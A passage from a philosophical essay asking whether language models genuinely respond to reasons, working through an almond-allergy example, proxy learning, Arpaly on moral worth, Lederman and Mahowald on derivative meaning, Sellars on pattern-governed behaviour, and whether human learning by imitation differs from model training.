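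The predictor that detects the danger has an advantage of about 0.115 bits per verdict, and roughly nine tenths of this comes from the 5% of messages in which the word appears without the danger or the danger without the word. In those messages, the predictor that relies on the word assigns a probability of only 0.14 to the verdict that most writers reach. If the word matched the danger in 99% of messages, the advantage would shrink to about 0.025 bits. If it matched in all of them, there would be no advantage, as with the flies and the specks. What a model learns to track therefore depends heavily on unusual texts.

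The condition that the network can learn to detect the danger also matters. The word is a single token, whereas the danger depends on combining what Maya can't eat with what marzipan contains. A network may well learn to detect the word first and the danger later, or never. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock. It first memorised particular sums and only later learned a general method.

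Suppose each predictor now gives advice by choosing the verdict it assigns the higher probability. On ordinary messages, the predictor that uses the word is right about the danger 95% of the time, and the other is right 100% of the time. On messages that have the word without the danger, or the danger without the word, the figures are 0% and 100%. A test made of ordinary messages would therefore give a score of 95% to a system that never responds to the danger.

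### When the writers are wrong

So far the writers' mistakes have been random. Suppose instead that most of the writers wrongly believe baking makes almonds harmless to people with almond allergies. When the dish is an almond cake, 90% of them say "serve it", even though the cake would make Maya ill.

A predictor that followed the danger here, and gave "don't" a probability of 0.90, would have an average loss of about 3 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for one that gave "serve it" a probability of 0.90. Training on these texts now pushes the weights away from tracking the reason. The best predictor follows the danger when the dish is marzipan and the writers' false belief when it is an almond cake, so its verdicts on almond cakes never agree with the danger.

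Tracking reasons is different from tracking human verdicts, though the two look alike wherever people judge well. We can separate them with the same sort of test, by keeping the danger fixed and changing what the writers believe about it. The best predictor's verdict changes with the belief, even if it has complete information about almonds and uses no shortcut, because it is predicting what people would say. This is a better argument for the proxy version than the one about verbal cues, because a more powerful network could learn to do without the cues but would only copy the writers' error more exactly.

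The argument covers only training that rewards agreement with writers, so we still have to measure how often finished models repeat common errors. It also leaves open whether a model that predicts the error has detected the danger.

The predictor has succeeded if its function is to predict writers, but it has failed badly if its function is to advise the host. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that theories that explain what a state represents by what it reliably tracks have trouble with errors of this kind. Her example is that objects could turn out to have no colours, in which case our experiences misrepresent them all in the same way. The writers' error about baking is similarly regular and widely shared. If "dangerous" meant whatever reliably leads these writers to say "don't", almond cake would not be dangerous even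 though it would still make Maya ill.

### Moved by a reason, or thinking of it as one?

Suppose a model passes all these tests, so that its advice depends on the danger and on nothing that merely accompanies it. Whether it responds to the reason *as such* depends on how we read that phrase. On the weaker reading, the model has to respond to the feature that is the reason. On the stronger reading, it also has to think of that feature as a reason.

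In *Moral Worth* (2002), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses moral praise using Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. She argues that he does the right thing by accident, and that this would be so even in a world where pursuing profit reliably led to right actions. If she is right, acting on something that perfectly correlates with a moral reason is still not acting on that reason. We can see the difference by asking whether the grocer would still charge fair prices if they stopped being profitable.

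Her next case shows that thinking of something as a reason is not enough. Ron believes that it is wrong to kill Jews but not wrong to kill anyone else. He would like to kill Tamara, and he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. If she had not been Jewish, he would have killed her. Ron thinks of Tamara's being Jewish as a reason not to kill her, as the stronger reading requires, but it is not what makes killing her wrong.

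Huckleberry Finn is the reverse case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner and therefore wrong. He thinks it over, finds no excuse, and decides to turn Jim in. When the chance comes, he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak and bad. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has spent weeks talking to Jim and has come to perceive him as a person like himself, without ever drawing that conclusion. He even apologises to Jim, to his own surprise. If Huck holds back because Jim is a person, he acts for the reason that makes his action right, although he thinks he has no such reason.

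On a rival reading by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, Huck is just soft-hearted and cannot bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if some primitive mechanism had moved him, like the one that makes us fond of animals with big eyes. The two readings differ over what Huck would have done in other circumstances. If only the sight of chains held him back, he would have betrayed Jim in some way that spared him the sight, whereas if Jim's being a person held him back, he would have refused even then. The test for a proxy therefore applies to Huck as it does to the chatbot, and it does not depend on what he thinks about reasons.

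In a later paper, also called *Moral Worth*, Arpaly offers a test that separates the two readings. Suppose a very clever teacher convinces two good people that morality requires something they had always rightly refused to do. Diana cares about doing whatever is right, so she starts doing what she had refused to do. Deirdre cares about the things that make actions right, such as people's wellbeing, so she still refuses. The test varies the belief about what counts as a reason and keeps the facts the same.

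Young children are another difficulty for the stronger reading. Suppose a small girl sees her brother fall and brings him his blanket. She comforts him whether or not he cries, but stops when she finds that he was only pretending. Her behaviour depends on whether he is hurt, although she may not know what a reason is. It is hard to say what she is responding to if not his pain.

Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have also argued that people must be able to act for reasons without deliberating first. People deliberate for reasons, so if acting for a reason always required earlier deliberation, that deliberation would require deliberation before it, and nobody could ever begin. Their argument refutes the view that every response to a reason comes from deliberation, but allows a milder view, on which a person regards something as a reason without stopping to think about it.

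The stronger reading has defenders, including the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who holds that people infer a conclusion only if they *take* their premises to justify it. Without a condition like this, it is hard to explain why moving from "it contains almonds" to "Maya can't eat it" is an inference, but moving from "it contains almonds" to a memory of your grandmother's kitchen is not. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find the condition too intellectual, because it excludes unconscious reasoning and most animals. These critics prefer to distinguish inference by the kind of process involved.

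Barbara Herman argues that an action has moral worth only if the agent's interest in acting rightly makes it no accident that the action is right. John McDowell allows that an animal running from danger responds to a reason in some sense, but he thinks rational animals can also step back from the urge to run and ask whether the danger gives them a reason to. *Detachment, Involvement, and Rationality* replies that people do many things for no reason they could state, and simply respond to the pull of a situation. It adds that these are not really responses to reasons, so it doesn't directly support the weaker reading either.

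I think the best case for the stronger reading comes from situations in which a reason stops being one. Suppose the host wants the marzipan only for a photograph. Someone who sees why the almonds count against serving it will see that they no longer matter, while someone who has merely learned to react to almonds and Maya may repeat the warning. But whether Maya will eat the marzipan is one more fact on which the advice should depend, and a system could respond to it without having the concept of a reason. The concept adds the ability to criticise one's own reasons and defend them to others, which seems necessary for being answerable for one's reasons but not for being moved by them.

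We cannot simply accept both readings, at least for moral praise. In the later paper, Arpaly argues that if wanting to do right is enough to earn esteem, then people who honestly believe they are acting rightly are not to blame when they act wrongly. By the same logic, people who honestly believe they are acting wrongly, as Huck does, would earn no esteem when they act rightly. But this argument is about who deserves credit, so Diana and Deirdre may still both be responding to something real, and a language model could respond to a guest's allergy without deserving praise.

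The proxy version is the claim that something other than the reason moves the model, so it requires only the weaker reading. A critic who relies on the stronger reading has a different complaint, which would apply to a model that passed every test for proxies, and to Huck and the small girl.

### Facts and words

Maya's allergy is a fact about her immune system, but the chatbot receives only a string of tokens. A critic could say that even a model that passes every test responds only to the sentence about her allergy, not to the allergy itself.

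This resembles what philosophers call the *distality problem*. When you see a dog, the dog causes a pattern of light on your retina, and the pattern causes your belief. The problem is to explain why your belief is about the dog and not the pattern, which is the nearer cause. Roche and Sober say that a theory goes too far if it implies that beliefs are never about events in the outside world. They examined eight theories that explain the content of a belief purely by causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could explain why a belief is about dogs and not about dogs or foxes, and others could explain why it is about the dog and not the retina, but none could do both. Statistics alone may not show that a model's states are about anything beyond the words, but they do not seem to show that a person's beliefs are about anything beyond the retina either.

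People often depend on words too. When Daniel tells Ruth about his walnut allergy, she hears a series of sounds, but we still say that she leaves out the walnuts because he is allergic. The host can express the same fact in different words, by writing in French or saying that almonds put Maya in hospital. If the chatbot's advice stays the same, it doesn't depend on the wording. If the host uses the same words but is lying, the chatbot will give the wrong advice, but Ruth would also be misled if Daniel lied to her.

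But Ruth has other ways to find out. She might see Daniel eat a slice of walnut cake and come to no harm. A chatbot without tools has only the conversation, where it can at best notice a contradiction. So a true statement in a prompt gives a model roughly the same access to a reason that testimony gives a person, except that the model has fewer ways to check it. This assumes that the model can understand the statement. Critics who think a model's states have no meaning of their own would deny that it can.

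Goldstein and Levinstein reply to such critics that cats are still causally connected to the model, though through a long chain, because cats cause people to write about cats and those texts change the model. They also discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two islands and learns to imitate them. An islander then describes a catapult, which the octopus has never seen. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about whether the octopus can represent it. They suggest that a capable enough listener could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, but admit that there is little direct evidence of language models doing so.

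Function may matter more than the length of the chain. Millière and Buckner note that predicting the next token seems to give a model's states only the function of keeping track of words. They also report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can give those states the function of carrying information about the world, because it rewards factual accuracy. If so, a model needs the right training history, and cameras or a body are neither necessary nor enough. But the people who rank the answers judge accuracy by their own beliefs, so if they think that baking makes almonds safe, they will reward a chatbot that recommends the almond cake.

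With some reasons, there is hardly any gap between the fact and the words that describe it. If a user pastes in a program that divides by zero or a proof with an invalid step, the reason to change it is in the text the model receives.

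## Can a text be rational only because its human sources were?

Suppose a chatbot's advice about Maya's allergy does depend on what is in each dish. According to the origin version of the objection, the advice would still owe its rationality to the people whose writing the model learned from, just as the medical judgement in a flow chart belongs to the doctor who drew it. No one seems to have worked this idea out in detail for rationality, but Lederman and Mahowald (2024) have done so for meaning in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. They ask how a new sentence could get its meaning from sentences that people wrote, and whether this could account for the meaning of everything a model writes.

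### Models as libraries

They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's proposal that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or print, which people use to learn from what others have found out. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. In their view, she is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

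Farrell and colleagues compare language models to markets, in which a price sums up more about supply and demand than any buyer or seller knows. A model similarly does more than store text, because it summarises and rearranges a body of writing too large for anyone to read. But they think new ideas have to come from people, who can observe a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. They allow that some future system might innovate as people do, but they deny that making language models larger would achieve this. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on their work, calls it a category error to think of these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

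Lederman and Mahowald call their version of the view *bibliotechnism*. It adds the explicit claim that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. In their terms, a word has *basic* meaning if an agent (something with such states) produced it directly. Otherwise, any meaning it has is *derivative*. So if bibliotechnism is true, any meaning a model's sentences have must be derivative.

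### From a photocopier to a language model

Suppose a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The word "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet in the 423rd printed copy of her book, and in a photocopy of the page. Nobody has to intend this. If the page blew into a faulty photocopier that copied it by accident, the name on the copy would still refer to Shakespeare, because the right kind of causal chain connects it to the word the biographer wrote.

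A program might instead pick single words at random from its training texts and string them together. Each word would keep its meaning, for the same reason as on the photocopy. Nearly all the sequences would be gibberish, but very rarely the program would happen to write "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that this sequence as a whole has no meaning, just as a sentence formed in sand by the wind has none. Each word's history connects it to human writing, but nothing in that history connects the words to one another. Lederman and Mahowald call this missing connection the "glue".

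A slightly better program takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another name from its texts. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might write "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody had thought of it before, but it means something. The program reliably keeps the grammar of the original sentence, so the new sentence gets its structure as well as its words from the texts.

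Grammar is not enough to make a model's sentence meaningful, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical and means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose *intelligibility*. A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. The sentence in the sand is intelligible but not meaningful. To be meaningful, a model's sentence must also be intelligible *because* its training texts were.

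They offer a rough test for this "because", which is whether the model's output would reliably have a property if the training texts had it, and lack it if they didn't. They think modern language models pass this test for intelligibility, since these models nearly always write intelligible text and would write gibberish if they had learned from gibberish. They did not train a model on gibberish to check, but the prediction is fairly safe because pretraining rewards a model for matching its training texts, whatever they are like.

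The test concerns what a system's output depends on, not how the system works inside. A photocopier responds only to marks on paper, but it reliably copies words. A model trained on letters could likewise write meaningful words if it reliably spelled them. A program that chooses each word based only on the previous one does less well. If it writes "Shakespeare wrote plays", it chose "plays" because that word often follows "wrote", and "Shakespeare" did not directly influence the choice. Lederman and Mahowald think such a sentence probably has no meaning as a whole.

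### From meaning to reasons

Lederman and Mahowald do not apply their account to rationality, but suppose we extend it by replacing "intelligible" with "well supported by reasons". Advice is well supported if the facts it relies on favour it. A model trained mostly on texts that contain well-supported advice will mostly give well-supported advice, while one trained only on texts about astrology will give astrological advice. A base model therefore seems to pass both parts of the test. Its good advice about Maya would then be good because its sources reasoned well, even if none of them had heard of Maya.

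The comparisons with parrots and mirrors explain only repetition, but this account of the origin version explains how advice that nobody has given before could be good because earlier advice was good. It also allows that the model's advice depends on the almonds rather than on the word "allergic", so it does not need the proxy version to be true. Researchers could test part of it by training one model on sound arguments and another on unsound arguments about the same subjects.

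But support is much harder to pass on than intelligibility. The program that swaps names keeps sentences intelligible without any information about Shakespeare or Plato. Suppose a similar program starts from "Maya is allergic to almonds, so don't serve her marzipan" and replaces "marzipan" with "lemon sorbet". The new sentence is just as intelligible, but the allergy no longer supports the advice. To preserve the support, the program would have to choose only dishes that contain almonds. Its choices would then depend on what is in the dish, which is the dependence we look for when we ask whether a system responds to the reason. Formal logic is an exception, since uniform swaps of names and predicates leave a valid argument valid. Most everyday advice is not formally valid, so a system that passes on its support has to do much of what a reasoner does.

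The test also doesn't show whose rationality it is. The stone beside the fire would pass both parts of the test for warmth, although its warmth is its own. Lederman and Mahowald don't face this difficulty, because they define basic meaning as meaning that agents produce, and the bibliotechnist already holds that models are not agents. Their account then explains how a non-agent can write meaningful sentences. A critic who argued for the origin version in the same way would have to assume that the model does not itself respond to reasons, which is what the critic was trying to show.

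Training by reward could also make a model fail the second part of the test. Suppose its training texts were full of bad arithmetic, but developers rewarded the model whenever a calculator agreed with its sums. If it learned to add correctly, the quality of its arithmetic would not come from its texts. Farrell and colleagues stress how much models owe to human raters and users, but in this case the feedback would come from a calculator.

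### Could the outputs mean nothing at all?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that models' sentences have even derivative meaning. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, but most people would judge that what she said is false. So her intention, not the most natural interpretation, settles what "bat" means here. They extend the point to all words, because any sound could have meant something else under other conventions, and something has to connect a speaker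 to one set of conventions. If Sita says that there is something in the boot, only her intention determines whether she is using the British word for part of a car or the Canadian word for footwear. On their view, it is enough that one of her concepts, such as her concept of the animal, explains why she uses the word, and she doesn't have to think about conventions.

To support the second premise, they point out that a model receives text as numbered tokens, and that the token for "bat" has the same number whether the word means an animal or sports equipment. Training teaches the model which tokens tend to occur together. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and they see no way for the network to register that its numbers stand for words. On their view, people give the model's output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it,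 much as someone might read a sentence in an ant's trail. This pretence can still be a good way to learn things.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. A typical language model starts with the same vector, or list of numbers, for every "bat", but its later layers change that vector based on the surrounding words. By the time the model predicts what comes next, it can have quite different vectors for a bat in a cave and a bat at a cricket match. The model can therefore keep the information needed to tell the two uses apart, though this doesn't prove that either vector refers to anything.

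Many philosophers also reject the first premise. Pepp argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that human words get their meaning from both speakers' intentions and the language they use, while a model's words get theirs from the language alone. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theories on which a word's meaning depends on a community's practice of using it, or on the history of its reproduction. Sita's case shows that an intention can settle what words mean, but not that words mean nothing without one.

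Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because a photocopier preserves the meaning of the original, but they deny that a language model does this. If the people who wrote the training texts had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and had written exactly the same strings of words, training would have produced the same weights and the same output. They conclude that the output depends on "non-semantic proxies", not on intelligibility. This applies the proxy version of the objection to meaning.

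But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a book in English*, so this test would count against photocopies too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a photocopier keeps the whole text intact, so it needs no sensitivity to meaning, whereas a model rearranges what it learned. That difference is real, but speakers of English* would presumably find the model's output as intelligible as we do, because it would follow the patterns of their own writing. The example shows that the model works on the forms of words, but not that its sentences fail to inherit a meaning.

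If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right anyway, the origin version is false. A chatbot that wrote "Don't serve Maya marzipan" would have given no advice, so its words would contain no rationality to trace back to anyone. The host who read them would do all the reasoning.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism but also raise a problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if nobody in the training texts had called him that, the name's reference to him cannot have been copied from those texts.

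In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and then describes the picture using those names. Even the things it names did not exist until it drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to manage this task but do not report running it. In an earlier draft, they wrote that establishing how reliably models do such things would take much more work.

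Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*. If the new names refer, and all reference in a model's output is derivative, then human intentions must enter somewhere other than the training texts. They consider four places where this could happen.

One is human feedback during post-training, which might tie a model's words to its raters' goals. They reply that models without such feedback also write apparently meaningful text, and conjecture that these models could invent names well enough.

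The makers' intentions might also give a model's words their reference. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading still refers to that temperature because the makers intended every reading to stand for one. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* likewise appeals to "design intention", but denies that a model's names belong to the chains of communication through which people pass names on. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model for different purposes, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to make a chatbot. It would be odd if identical text about Marion Starlight referred to Robespierre only when it came from the second team's model.

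Perhaps the user who writes the prompt intends the new name, whatever it turns out to be, to refer to the person the model describes. To test this, they imagine feeding a model random prompts until one happens to match the original request. They judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, even though nobody had asked for a name.

Lederman and Mahowald find the fourth place, the reader, the most promising. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that what a model's words mean depends on what an interpreter could come to know from them. On this view, words written by the wind mean nothing, because they are too random to teach anyone anything. But suppose a species of frog had evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and the croak sounded like "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather from the frog, although the frog would not have said anything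 in English. Lederman and Mahowald present this as a difficulty to overcome, not a refutation.

These replies depend on judgements about strange cases that a bibliotechnist need not share. It is not obvious that a name produced from a random prompt refers to Robespierre. The bibliotechnist can also say that ordinary model text has derivative meaning but that the invented names refer to nothing. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this answer, although it implies that some apparently meaningful text has no meaning. The problem disappears if the model intended to refer to Robespierre, so they take the problem as some evidence that models have intentions, at least for those who think that a system has whatever mental states explain its behaviour well.

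### Reasons that no writer has considered

The corresponding problem for rationality would be a consideration that bears on a case no writer has met. It must be a fact that nobody has ever treated as a reason for anything. A new dish made of almonds does not qualify, because only its name is new, and many writers have already treated almonds as a reason for caution.

Suppose a model makes up a game that no one has written about. Two players take turns adding a coloured tile to a row, and a player loses if her tile has the same colour as the one three places before it. The row so far is red, blue, green. The red tile at the start is now a reason not to play red, and the model advises the player to avoid red for that reason. If the first tile had been yellow, the model would have allowed red. Since no one has written about this game, no writer has ever treated the colour of a tile three places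 back as a reason against a move.

Appealing to the other people involved helps even less here than it did with names. The raters never saw the game. The makers may have wanted the model to give good advice, but what they wanted does not determine whether its advice depends on the first tile. The player who asked for help may have no idea what to do. A reader can see that the advice is sound, but she could do so even if a coin toss had produced it, and the coin would still not be responsive to reasons.

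The parallel is not perfect. A name has no connection with its bearer until someone or something makes one, so a new name seems to require an intention. But reasons often exist before anyone notices them. The almonds in marzipan, for example, were a danger to Maya before anyone had thought about it. A model could therefore respond to a new reason without making a new connection. Its success in the game would be evidence that it responds to reasons, but this evidence would be weaker than the evidence Marion Starlight provides that it has intentions.

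Defenders of the origin version have a good reply to the game example. People have written a lot about games, and they agree that losing the game counts against a move. Perhaps the model learned this principle from them, and only its application is new. The doctor's flow chart also works for patients she has never met. But she decided in advance what to do about each combination of symptoms, and her chart gives no guidance on a symptom that has no branch. Nobody decided in advance what to do about a tile three places back, so the model had to apply the principle to that tile itself, even if it learned the principle from people.

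Farrell and colleagues expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare or absent in their training data. Experiments would have to show whether models usually fail at games like this one. If they do, there is little for the origin version to explain. If they succeed, another answer comes from the comparison with markets. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less tin even if they have never heard of the mine. A market is not an agent, but its prices can change in response to something new because some traders are responding to it at the time. The people who wrote the training texts, however, finished before the game existed, so none of them is responding to the red tile.

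## Do people also learn to respond to reasons by imitating others?

Ruth learned from adults that an allergy is a reason to leave walnuts out of a cake. They told her, or she saw them read the label on a packet before a party and copied them. She learned most of what she treats as a reason in much the same way. If a language model's rationality belongs to the people it learned from, then Ruth's should belong to her parents and teachers, and theirs to their own parents and teachers. Few people would accept that, so a critic who objects that the model learned from people has to find a relevant difference between its learning and Ruth's.

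### Conforming to a rule before following it

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a problem for the idea that learning a language means learning to obey rules for using its words. To obey a rule, a child would have to understand it, which seems to require a language. She would need another language to learn her first, a third to learn that one, and so on.

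Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, explains that Sellars escaped this regress by distinguishing two kinds of rule. "Keep your promises" is an *ought-to-do* rule, which agents follow by doing something because of the rule. "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour" is an *ought-to-be* rule. A clock can conform to it without understanding anything, as long as a clockmaker who does understand it has done his job. Akagi traces the clock example to Sellars (1969), in *Language as thought and as communication*.

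Parents can train a child to respond correctly without the child trying to follow a rule. Suppose Ruth praises her two-year-old son, Ben, when he sees a walnut and says "nut", and again when he says "nuts, not for Daniel", and corrects him when he gets these wrong. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, calls what Ben does *pattern-governed behaviour*. It fits a pattern because something has reinforced the tendencies that fit and extinguished those that don't, not because Ben intends it to fit. The reinforcement need not be deliberate, since natural selection produced the dances of bees in this way.

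Sellars thought that every language needs three kinds of trained pattern. Speakers respond to things with words, as Ben does when he sees the walnut. They move from some words to others, as in "nuts, so not for Daniel". They also move from words to action, as when Ben says "I'll put it back" and does. At first, Ben only makes noises that sound like words, and we call them words because of what they will become. They are words once he has learned how to use them together.

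At three, Ben refuses to let Daniel have a doughnut because it has "nut" in it. Ruth explains his mistake. A year or two later, he explains the same mistake to his little sister, and catches himself when he is about to make another like it. Ben has reached the later stage that Sellars describes, in which a child can think about what people say as well as about things like walnuts. He can therefore criticise and train other speakers, and finally himself. He may even devise standards that nobody taught him. Sellars adds that children grope towards all of these abilities at once, rather than finishing one stage before starting the next.

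Even an adult at the later stage relies on trained patterns. Sellars compares two people, Jones and Smith. Jones moves from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". Smith reasons that he is entitled to state the first sentence, that this entitles him to state the second, and that he will therefore state it. Only Jones infers one sentence from the other, because Smith is reasoning about what he is entitled to state. So on Sellars's view, a person can draw an inference without thinking about what justifies it, but to be a full member of the linguistic community, she must also be able to reason as Smith does.

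Pretraining fits the definition of pattern-governed behaviour quite well, because it strengthens some tendencies in the network and weakens others. But Ruth knows the rule she is teaching, whereas the people who wrote the training texts were not teaching a model anything. The model is also rewarded for matching their mistakes. Post-training is closer to what Ruth does, since the people who rank answers have some idea of what an answer ought to be like.

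A text-only model also lacks the patterns that connect words to things and to actions, though models that process images or run programs have some version of both. It is hard to say how much that version matters, partly because, as Gauker (2025) objects, Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are.

John McDowell develops a related idea in *Mind and World* (1994). Infants begin as mere animals with an unusual potential, and upbringing gives them a *second nature*, meaning habits of thought and action that become part of what they are. McDowell describes a language as, among other things, a store of wisdom about what is a reason for what. Children inherit this store before they can judge it, along with a duty to keep criticising it. On his view, a good upbringing teaches a child to notice reasons that were there already. Ben therefore does more than copy Ruth's response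 to Daniel's allergy, because he can now notice other people's allergies for himself.

A language model learns from much of the same tradition. McDowell would not conclude that it has a second nature, since he is describing how upbringing transforms an animal that already perceives and acts. But his account does show how someone can learn what counts as a reason entirely from a tradition and still herself be responding to reasons.

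### Copying steps that do nothing

*Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), suggests that children copy even actions they can't see the point of. In the experiment, young chimpanzees from an African sanctuary and children aged three and four watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some of her actions did nothing to get the reward out. For example, she pushed the tool into a hole in the top of the box, where it could not reach the reward, before using it in the opening where it could.

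Horner and Whiten used two versions of the box. One was opaque, so observers couldn't tell which actions were necessary. The other was clear, so they could see that putting the tool in the top hole didn't help get the reward. The chimpanzees copied both the useless and the useful actions when the box was opaque, but when it was clear they mostly skipped the useless ones and went for the reward. The children copied the useless actions with both boxes.

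Psychologists call this *over-imitation*, and adults do it too. According to *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), it may help people pass on complicated skills accurately, but a person who copies every step lacks the causal understanding needed to change the procedure when circumstances change. The models that rowed the goat back and forth across the river made a similar mistake. If that mistake showed that the models could not respond to reasons at all, the children's over-imitation would show that the children could not either.

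The experiment does not show that the children failed to see that the actions were useless. They may have thought that the adult knew something they didn't, or that this was how people open such a box. Horner and Whiten suggest that children are more susceptible than chimpanzees to cultural conventions. Trusting a competent adult is also often reasonable. Yiu and colleagues report that children leave some things out when they copy, such as failed attempts and obvious mistakes. Their copying is partly blind and partly selective. We would need to know whether a model's copying is ever selective in the same way.

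### Beliefs that were useful to have

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street raises a more radical worry about where human judgements come from. Most people judge that the survival of their children gives them a reason to act. Ancestors who were inclined to judge this way looked after their children, and so left more descendants. This explanation does not assume that the judgement is true. People can reflect on their values and revise them, but only by using other values, which natural selection also influenced.

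Street argues against the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks about them. If selection had nothing to do with such truths, it would have led us to them only by an astonishing coincidence. She compares this to setting off for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Street thinks it explains less to say that selection favoured people who grasped the truth about value than to say, more simply, that certain judgements made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them reproduce. She concludes that value depends on our attitudes, rather than that all our judgements about value are wrong.

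Her argument has the same structure as the superfluity version of the objection, except that the explanation is natural selection rather than training on human text. Anyone who accepts this inference for models has to explain why natural selection does not make our own responsiveness to reasons equally superfluous.

The parallel is weaker for ordinary facts. Selection favoured people who noticed tigers because there were tigers, so a complete explanation of this ability has to mention tigers. Similarly, if a model learned to detect a danger because real dangers shaped what people wrote, a complete explanation of its ability might have to mention those dangers. Street's argument therefore applies mainly to the step from "this would make Daniel ill" to "so there is a reason not to do it".

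### What follows if people are no exception

We can now state the reply as a short argument.

1. If learning to respond to reasons by imitation, or through some process that was not aimed at the truth, showed that a system does not really respond to reasons, then people would not really respond to reasons.
2. People do respond to reasons.
3. So such an origin does not show that a system fails to respond to reasons.

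The argument is valid, and a critic who rejected its second premise could no longer contrast models with people. The idea that rationality always belongs to whoever passed it on also has a problem. Ruth learned from her parents, who learned from theirs, but this chain eventually reaches ancestors who could not reason at all. At some point, creatures became rational without getting their rationality from anyone rational. If that was possible for them, having learned from others cannot be what prevents Ruth's rationality from being her own.

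Daniel Dennett made a similar point about intentionality in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). In his example, someone who wants to spend several centuries in a freezing chamber builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid threats and make plans that its builder could not foresee. If its goals are really the builder's, as a critic would say, then by the same reasoning our own goals and thoughts would be derived too, since natural selection built human bodies and brains in a way that served the survival of genes. Dennett accepts this and thinks derived intentionality is the only kind anyone has. Someone who finds that absurd could instead conclude that serving as a means to another's ends does not make a system's states derivative.

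In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They list eight things that critics say it lacks, including a body, the ability to feel pleasure, and original (not merely derived) intentionality. They generally reply either that ChatGPT has the thing in question or that having a mind does not require it. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and infer that it has whatever such understanding requires. On their view, ChatGPT therefore has original intentionality if understanding the question requires it, and can understand the question without it if not.

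This will not persuade a critic like Keshet, who would deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT understanding a question. On his view, we observe an appropriate reply, and the dispute is about what produced it. The appeal to human learning is stronger against this objection, because it assumes nothing about what ChatGPT understands.

Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about what they call the "Just an X" fallacy, a close relative of the redescription fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. Likewise, calling a model a text predictor doesn't show that it is just a text predictor. A more careful critic adds that predicting text explains everything the model does, which is close to the superfluity version. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to show this, either for models or for human brains. They also accuse the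 critic of begging the question, because if what the model does includes understanding questions, explaining it doesn't show that the understanding is absent, and if it doesn't include understanding, the critic has assumed the conclusion. This second accusation is hasty, because a critic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as writing certain words after certain prompts, and then ask which explanation of it is best.

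### What happens after the copying

Critics can accept that people begin by imitating but deny that they only imitate. Their revised objection, that models learn *only* by imitation, no longer applies to Ruth. The three differences that seem to matter most are correction by the world, needs, and exploration.

If Ruth told Ben that a candle flame was safe to touch, he would soon find out that she was wrong, whereas pretraining would teach a model only that she had written it. Yiu and colleagues, who also regard language models as a cultural technology, distinguish passing on knowledge from processes that seek the truth, such as perception and the testing of theories. They say that nothing in the training of language models seeks truth in this way, and suspect that human feedback may only remove the most obvious errors. They allow that some other systems that learn by reward come closer, because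 these systems act on their surroundings and build models of them.

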